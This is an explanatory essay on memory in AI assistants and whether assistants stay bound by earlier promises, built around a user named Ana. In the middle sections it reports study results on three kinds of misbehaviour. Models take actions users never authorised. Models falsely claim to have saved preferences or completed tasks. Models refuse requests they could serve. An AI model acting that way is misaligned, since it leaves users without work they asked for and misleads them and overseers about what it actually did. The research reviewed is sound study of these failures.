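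*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) examined what makes a model follow an outdated note, using 300 written scenarios and four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In half the scenarios, the outdated note was the only source of the answer, and the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. In the other half, the context also contained the current value from an authoritative source. The smallest model then followed a plain outdated note 19% of the time, and the larger ones almost never did.

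Making the outdated note look newer reversed this pattern. With the most misleading version, the largest model followed the note every time and the smallest followed it 63% of the time. Dating the note just one day after the current value caused most of the effect. Hu and Ramachandran found that the larger models read the dates correctly, so they may have been misled because they understood the dates.

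This could happen to Ana by accident if software that revises notes in the background gives each one the date of its revision. The March figure could then appear to date from June and outrank a test that Ana ran in April.

### Errors in a store the model writes for itself

An assistant that saves its answers and later reads them back can end up with many entries that all repeat one mistake.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with invented facts, such as a financial figure for a company that doesn't exist. The false version of each fact differed from the true one by one digit. A store started with ten records, nine of them false in the main experiment. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, the model answered a question about the fact, and the software added the answer to the store without removing any records.

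Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with a mostly false store, 39 with a mostly true one, and the other eight in between. Two runs of Gemma 3 27B diverged early, although seven of the first eight records were false in both. In one run, the model began with the true answer and gave it 148 times out of 150. In the other, it began with the false answer and gave it 146 times.

Nine false records out of ten is an extreme starting point, and no model could have known the invented facts from training. When Chen and colleagues used real capital cities, knowledge from training gave some protection. If every retrieved record was false, the models copied the error 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Retrieving records by text similarity instead of at random pushed stores further towards whichever version they had started with.

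Agreement among an assistant's own notes is therefore weak evidence. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, propose tracing each entry back to the records it came from, so that five summaries of one remark count as one source. In the calculation, a copy has c = 1, so its agreement adds nothing. If "10,000 writes a second" appears in a project note, a summary and a plan that the assistant drafted in April, Ana's only evidence for the figure may still be what the assistant told her in March.

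Chen and colleagues tested a majority vote that admitted a new answer to the store only if it agreed with most earlier ones. The vote did no harm when few stored answers were false, but it kept corrections out when most were. Adding verified answers worked better, especially early on. When 15 were added at the start, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 40% when 15 were added at the end and 47% when none were added.

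### Keeping the wording, the speaker and the date

The simplest remedy for lost hedges and missing evidence is to keep the original record. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that kept raw records of their past work were 76.6% accurate. Agents whose software kept rewriting its notes were 43.2% accurate, and adding new notes without overwriting old ones raised this only to 50.0%.

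Raw records take up more space, and a model reading them may still miss a hedge. When Kwon used the word-for-word store, only Sonnet took account of the casual wording without further help. A more compact option is to tell the model that writes the notes to preserve how sure the speaker sounded. With this instruction, wrong approvals based on hedged remarks fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on confident remarks.

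Adding a warning to a confident note is less reliable. When Kwon labelled the information as unverified, two of the five models approved as many access requests as before. A firm instruction not to trust the note stopped the wrong approvals, but the models then refused to decide even when the note was correct. So "A probably handles 10,000 writes a second" is likely to work better than "A handles 10,000 writes a second (unverified)".

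Recording the speaker addresses a different problem, which is that a note can give a claim more authority than its source justifies. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods of writing memories with each of seven models. They compared conversations in which the user stated something with conversations in which it came only from another source, such as the assistant or an outside report. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim too much authority. For example, some stored an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. In a later session, the assistant might then buy Ana a licence for A just because it had once recommended it.

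Zhan and colleagues then tested whether models would act on such notes. When nothing indicated a note's source, the models took an action the user hadn't authorised in 50.3% of cases. Mentioning the source in the sentence reduced this only to 40.5%, which fits Kwon's finding that models pay little attention to a named source. A separate label stating what the note could justify reduced it to 5.8%, and combining the label with the named source reduced it to 2.7%. The label probably worked better because it stated how to use the note, which a model has to work out for itself when given only a speaker's name.

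These labels concern permission, however, and a statement from the right person can still be false. Alpay and Alpay also found that labelling sources may not be enough. In a small pilot, a model with 0.5 billion weights answered 45 of 64 questions correctly when each record had a source label. Adding one contradictory summary, clearly labelled as the assistant's, reduced this to 34. Leaving out the assistant's summaries necessarily kept the score at 45, because the model never saw them. The model was so small that its answers often changed with the order of the options, so the result may not hold for current assistants. Leaving out everything the assistant wrote would also deprive Ana of whatever it got right in March.

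Source and date together helped more in the tests by Hu and Ramachandran. When the context contained both an outdated and a current value, adding source and date raised the largest model's accuracy from 41% to 95% and the smallest model's from 49% to 79%. Removing the outdated value worked better still, with accuracies of 95% to 100%. But removal, like overwriting a note, hides the revision. Marking the old value as replaced and linking it to the new one would keep the revision visible.

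### A second source for Ana's figure

A good note for Ana might read: "On March 12, the assistant told Ana that A probably handles about 10,000 writes a second, based on the vendor's benchmark on its own servers. The figure had not been tested on Ana's servers." This note keeps the hedge, the speaker and the date, and identifies the evidence so a later session can look it up. The note should give the date of the original statement and list the date of any later edit separately.

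Even this note can't show that the figure is right, so the assistant needs a second source to check it. Kwon gave three models a note that wrongly described Alice as an administrator, together with a staff directory that showed her real status. All three made the correct decision every time, but the directory was always right and was identified to them as authoritative. Adding material can increase errors when no source is known to be reliable. In *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filled a memory store with both correct answers and common misconceptions. The rate of false answers rose from 23.0% with no memory to 53.0%.

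The second source should also be unlikely to share the first one's errors. A load test on Ana's own servers qualifies, because its mistakes, such as a badly chosen mix of orders, have little to do with what a language model learned in training. Asking the same assistant again in a new chat is a poor choice, and a different company's model may be only a little better. A web page that repeats the vendor's benchmark doesn't count as a second source.

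Suppose the assistant said in both March and June that A could handle 10,000 writes a second, and c = 0.8, so it is 72% confident. Ana then runs a test that is right 95% of the time and finds that A handles only 6,000. The chance that the earlier answer was right falls to about 12%. If the two sessions had been fully independent, it would still fall to about 22%, so the assistant should accept her result in either case.

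## Promises from earlier sessions and who is bound by them

In March, Ana's assistant also promised to check her backup plan before proposing any change. The speed figure can go out of date, and the assistant can give up its opinion about database A if it has good reasons and acknowledges the change. It can't drop the promise in the same way, because it owes the check to Ana. She can release it from the promise, but it is still bound if it forgets.

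This makes a written record more useful for a promise than for a claim. The line "A handles 10,000 writes a second" is of little use in June without its source. But if the line "I promised Ana to check her backup plan before proposing any change" is true, it gives the assistant nearly everything it needs to work out what to do, even if the assistant doesn't remember what happened in March or know why it made the promise.

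### What a note of a promise can establish

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, write a commitment as c = ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, meaning that an agent A owes a creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds. In the note, y is Ana, α is checking her backup plan, and φ is that the assistant is about to propose a change, but A is identified only by the word "I".

One could object that whoever reads the note in June isn't the one who made the promise. A stranger who finds a diary with the entry "I promised to feed the cat" learns that someone made a promise, but he isn't bound by it. If the diary's owner has lost his memory but recognises his handwriting, he learns from the same entry that he has to feed the cat. Shoemaker's work on quasi-memory suggests that an accurate record can leave open whose past it describes. So someone who reads the note can know what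 Ana is owed without knowing who owes it.

Forgetting a promise doesn't cancel it, so the objection can't rest on forgetting. It is stronger if it means that the assistant in June is a different party from the one in March. But someone who didn't make a promise may still have to keep it. A new clerk who reads "We promised Mrs Lee delivery on Friday" in a shop's files has to arrange the delivery, because the shop made the promise and the clerk acts for the shop. The assistant might be like the diary's owner, the stranger or the clerk, depending on who made the promise in March.

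The note might also be false, or record something the assistant has no right to do. Alpay and Alpay prove that a correctly signed record can be untrue, because the signer may have been mistaken. In their design, a stored sentence such as "I should agree" can't authorise an action, and only the owner can change what the system may do, through a separate channel. Checking a backup plan because of a mistaken note would waste a few minutes. But if a note reads "I promised to send Ana's backups to this address", the assistant should ask Ana before acting on it.

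### Promises that nothing can carry forward

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study promises that an assistant can't keep because of how it is set up. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" won't run tomorrow unless the user writes to it or the software includes a scheduler. "I'll remember that next time" is empty without a memory feature, and so is a promise that a colleague will call if the assistant can't pass on the request. In each case, one can tell that the promise is empty as soon as the assistant makes it.

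Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time." They tested four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on these requests in five setups. One setup had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. Of the other three, one added a scheduler, one a memory store, and one a way to hand work to people. Most of the results come from assistants given a general-purpose prompt.

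With no tools and no description of the setup, 45.9% of replies failed, either by making an empty promise (37.2%) or by claiming to have done something that hadn't happened (8.7%). The failure rate was 82.0% for requests to remember something for next time, most of which the researchers had written themselves. A language model labelled the replies and tended to flag too many failures, but the overall failure rate would be at least 31.5% even if none of the doubtful cases were failures.

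A memory store reduced failures to 28.8%. In 10.4% of replies, the model told the user it had saved a preference when it hadn't called the save tool. When it made a promise it could have kept by using the tool, it failed to do so 8.6% of the time. If this happened to Ana, the assistant would have told her it would remember her backups, but the June session would have no record of it.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools and never falsely claimed to have done something. It usually replied that it couldn't do what the user asked. But it also labelled the replies, including its own, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

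Telling the open models what their setup could do nearly halved their failure rate, to 25.0%, when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction to use the right tool or refuse removed more failures, but it also made the models refuse requests they could have served. Having the model rewrite any reply flagged as a failure was more effective and led to fewer needless refusals. None of the three methods got the models to use their tools more reliably. Rewriting removed the promise from the reply, which is more honest but still leaves Ana without the check.

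Tang and colleagues counted a promise as backed if the model called a suitable tool, regardless of what it wrote with that tool. A model that promised to check Ana's backups and then saved "Ana uses database A" would have passed. The study also ended with the model's reply, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have kept the promise later.

### When the record leaves out what was promised

A note can also record that the assistant promised something but not what it promised. Suppose the assistant tells Ana, "I've picked a day in June for a surprise test of your backups, and I won't change it." If it doesn't tell her the day and nothing stores it, the June session has no day to keep to.

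*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* proves a general version of this point. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the visible pattern is "_ a _ e" and both "cake" and "game" still fit. If the player guesses K, the host must say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game". A model that has only the conversation to go on receives the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in each and can't be certain of answering correctly in both. The model may have picked a word in its private reasoning on an earlier turn, but standard chat software discards that reasoning before the next turn.

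The researchers tested this by having four open models host a game for four turns, then splitting the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked the model for its secret word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other candidates. Models without an added memory system passed in 2% to 12% of games, and models with one of four existing memory systems passed in 0% to 14%. Those systems stored what had appeared in the conversation, which did not include the secret word.

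The model passed in 76% to 100% of games when the software made it rewrite a private note on every turn, and in 12% to 78% when it could decide whether to update the note. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models don't reliably use memory tools even when they have them. The test took place within one conversation, but the proof applies equally to a June session that receives only the visible part of the March chat.

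Ana's actual promise doesn't have this problem, because the assistant stated it in full. Anyone with the sentence has all of it.

### Reading a promise and keeping it

An assistant may have the promise in its context in June and still propose a change without looking at the backups. Psychologists call remembering to do something at the right time prospective memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) separates three states of an intention in an AI agent: pending, when the agent still has it; ready, when the time to act has come; and acted on. Reaching one state doesn't guarantee reaching the next. *PM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark by Liu and Gabriel, tests whether an agent carries out, updates or withholds a stored intention at the right moment, not just whether it can recall it. Tang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agents fail to act on delayed intentions.

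Wei and colleagues measured such failures in a simulated office chat. A member of staff asked a shared assistant to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. The researchers inserted the assistant's promise themselves, in the same words every time. After other messages, an automatic notice announced that the condition had been met. Even when nobody had cancelled the request, the six models failed to carry it out in 8% to 64% of runs. Some of these failures occurred because one type of request left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, and some models asked for the text instead of acting.

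The researchers had inserted the promise, so no model that kept it had written it. GPT-6.1 Sol kept it in 83% of the runs without a cancellation. A model can evidently act on a promise in its own role without having made it, so promise-keeping is no better than consistency as a sign that the model recognises its own past, though it is still what Ana wants.

### Who can cancel it

Suppose one of Ana's colleagues tells the assistant in June, "Don't bother with the backup check." The colleague may outrank Ana, but the assistant made the promise to Ana. Wei and colleagues hold that only three kinds of people can release an agent from a promise: the creditor (here, Ana), anyone she has named to decide for her, and anyone authorised by the policy of the organisation running the agent. The assistant is not on that list, so it can't release itself by announcing a fresh start.

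If the colleague says "Ana told me she doesn't need the check," he is reporting that she released the assistant from its promise, so the assistant should ask her. If he says "Someone has already checked the backups," he is giving information that anyone may supply, but the assistant should verify it before dropping the promise.

Wei and colleagues varied who cancelled the request and how in 1,440 scripted episodes, and used 1,080 of them for the results. The table gives the results for episodes where the assistant's instructions didn't explain who could cancel.

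| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Carried it out after the creditor or her delegate cancelled | Dropped it without asking her after a colleague or bot cancelled | Obeyed a colleague who revived a promise she had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% | 94% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 53% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 32% | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% | 72% |
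| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 8% |

The two smaller models at the top tended to acknowledge a cancellation and then ignore it. The larger Qwen model and GPT-6.1 Sol kept track of cancellations but accepted them too readily. When a colleague of equal rank plainly told them to drop the request, the Qwen model did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. Llama dropped it in 61% of runs, but it did so at least as often when nobody had cancelled anything, so it probably lost track of the promise more often than it followed the colleague's instruction.

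Adding a paragraph that explained who could cancel a promise largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person. It helped much less with models that lost track of cancellations, and GPT-6 Luna carried out cancelled promises more often with the paragraph (49% of runs) than without it (21%).

The researchers also showed the models a correct record of the open promise and its creditor after every message. Gemma then carried out cancelled promises in 74% of runs, up from 53%, because the record still listed the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. Adding a line on whether anyone had released the promise lowered the rate to 32%. A note for Ana's assistant should therefore include Ana's name, whether the promise is still open, and who last changed that.

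When five of the models also kept such a record themselves, four of them almost never carried out a cancelled promise. But without the paragraph about who could cancel, all five recorded a cancellation by the wrong person as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. GPT-6 Luna did best with both the record and the paragraph, responding correctly in 83% of runs, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone.

All of this happened within one context, with at most 21 steps between the cancellation and the notice. In Ana's case, a colleague's "don't bother" might enter the store in April as "Backup check no longer needed", and the June session would have no record that the wrong person had cancelled the check.

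### Who made the promise in March?

Ana would probably say that "the assistant" promised. She could mean the model, whatever took part in that one conversation, a character that appears in many conversations, or the company.

The model is the simplest candidate, and it may still be in use in June. But as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, a model in this sense is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, so making the promise had no effect on it. The same model was also talking to many other people in March, and it behaves very differently from one conversation to another. If the model made the promise, it owes Ana the check in all those conversations, including those where her name never appeared. The promise would also lapse when the company replaced the model, although Ana had done nothing to give up her claim.

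The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads", a definition Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. Different computers may handle successive messages, and one running copy of a model succeeds another if it receives the conversation so far as its context. Chalmers calls this roughly a memory relation, and a thread is a chain of such successors. A thread can continue when the software switches models halfway through.

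Taken strictly, this definition puts the assistants of March and June in different threads, because a memory feature usually passes on only a few lines of the conversation. One could loosen the definition so that a note is enough to continue a thread, but then importing notes from ChatGPT into Claude might also continue one, and Claude would be bound by ChatGPT's promises. Congdon objects that any threads that exist must be very short, because software could in principle switch models at every word and Congdon expects that the reply would still be coherent. If so, no thread would last long enough to make a promise or keep one.

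If the threads are separate, the March thread promised that someone else would act in June. Tang and colleagues treat "a colleague will call you back" as empty unless the assistant can hand over the request, since one agent can't simply commit another. By the same reasoning, the March thread could promise a check in June only if it could leave the job for a later thread. Its memory note would then serve more as a task for that thread than as a record of what happened in March.

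Beckmann and Butlin defend a narrower candidate, the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal results for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. These results can include something like an intention. When Claude wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a pattern for "rabbit" was active before it began the second line and helped make the line end with that word. If another computer takes over running the same model, it usually recomputes these results from the transcript and gets almost the same ones. A different model would compute its own results from the same words, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model probably results in a new mind, even within a conversation.

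Their argument doesn't cover separate sessions, but a short note would let the June session rebuild very little of the state the assistant was in when it made the promise. But a person's promise doesn't lapse when she loses the state of mind in which she made it, so the loss of that state bears more on what happens to the assistant's mind between sessions than on whether the promise still binds.

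Jonathan Birch, whose view Beckmann and Butlin criticise, thinks the connections between one step and the next are too weak to support any of these candidates, and calls the lasting conversation partner an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the characters a model plays plausibly have minds and continue over time. A character is closer to what Ana thinks she is dealing with. Companies also shape it deliberately. Anthropic, for example, trains its models towards the character and values described in its constitution for Claude. The constitution leaves open what this character's past amounts to, and encourages Claude to consider what memory and continuity mean for something like itself without assuming they mean the same as they do for humans.

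There is some physical evidence for such characters. Beckmann and Butlin had Qwen 3 32B continue a conversation in which it had drifted into claiming to be conscious. Asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored results of processing its own earlier words towards the usual assistant character, and it called itself a "language model" every time. So the model seems to take its character partly from what it has stored about its own earlier turns. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and those stored results don't carry over to a new session.

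A shared character explains why the June assistant might want to keep the promise, but not why it is obliged to, since two equally honest people don't owe each other's debts. Beckmann and Butlin consider a similar objection, that these characters are more like personalities than individuals. They answer that each character in a given model may still count as a single mind, wherever it appears. On that view, the March and June assistants are the same party if the model is the same, but a change of model still makes them different parties.

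The company remains through all of these changes. Either the company or the application's developer decides what the memory feature stores, which model reads it, and whether the assistant can do what it promises. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that a language model has no moral history of its own, because any memory of its conduct is stored in databases that an institution controls. We can say that a human counsellor has made the same mistake before and expect her to change, whereas with a model we can only observe patterns over many calls.

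It is hard to hold the company to the promise because nobody there knew about it or agreed to it, and its software makes millions of promises. But a promise to look at a backup plan is the kind of help the company offers, so the company can't easily say the model lacked the authority to make it, as a shop could if a clerk promised a customer the building. Ana could also be dealing with two companies, one that trained the model and one that built the application. If the builder left out a memory store and didn't tell the model, the builder is more to blame for the empty promise.

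Beckmann and Butlin allow that no single answer may suit every purpose, and promises seem to be an example. Only the assistant in June can do the check before it proposes a change. If it doesn't, only a company can refund Ana or repair the memory feature. The clerk is therefore the best of the three comparisons, because a clerk may have to keep a promise that someone else made for the shop. The comparison requires both clerks to work for the same shop, but the second doesn't have to remember anything or be the same person as the first.

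### What the assistant can truthfully tell Ana

The assistant can honestly report what the record contains and say what it will do without first settling the philosophical question.

| Situation in June | A truthful reply |
|---|---|
| The same model, with a note of the promise | "My notes from March say I promised to check your backup plan before suggesting any change. Please send it to me first." |
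| A newer model from the same company | "An earlier version of this assistant promised to check your backup plan first, and I'll do that now." |
| Another company's model, with an imported note labelled "from ChatGPT" | "ChatGPT promised you this. I didn't, but I'm happy to take it on." |
| An imported note that has lost its label | "I have a note of a promise to check your backups. I can't tell which assistant made it, but I'll check them." |
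| No note, but Ana mentions the promise | "I have no record of that, though I may well have said it. Let me check the plan before we change anything." |

The assistant can say "I promised" in the first reply even if the threads are separate, because Ana will take "I" to mean the assistant she uses, much as a customer takes a clerk's "we" to mean the business. "I remember promising" would be false in every row. The second reply assumes that the note records which model wrote it. Many notes don't, and in that case the assistant should not say which version made the promise.

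A model from another company is in the same position as the stranger who finds the diary. ChatGPT's promise didn't bind Claude to do anything for Ana, and neither did moving the note from one store to the other. But the stranger can offer to feed the cat, and if the neighbour accepts, the stranger has made his own promise. Claude's "I'm happy to take it on" works the same way, as far as an assistant can promise anything. Making a new promise would help in the other rows too, because the assistant would then have given its word in the same session where it has to act. If the work might run into another session, the assistant should still save the new promise, and it should tell Ana it has saved it only if it has.

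A new promise can't make up for a broken one. Suppose an April session proposed a change without checking the backups, and Ana lost a day of orders. The June assistant can truthfully say, "You were owed a check in April and didn't get it," and help her recover the data. If it says "I'm sorry, I should have checked," it accepts blame based on a record. That is reasonable if the same company's assistant ran both sessions. If ChatGPT made the mistake, Claude would be apologising for something it had no part in, and Ana should take her complaint to OpenAI.
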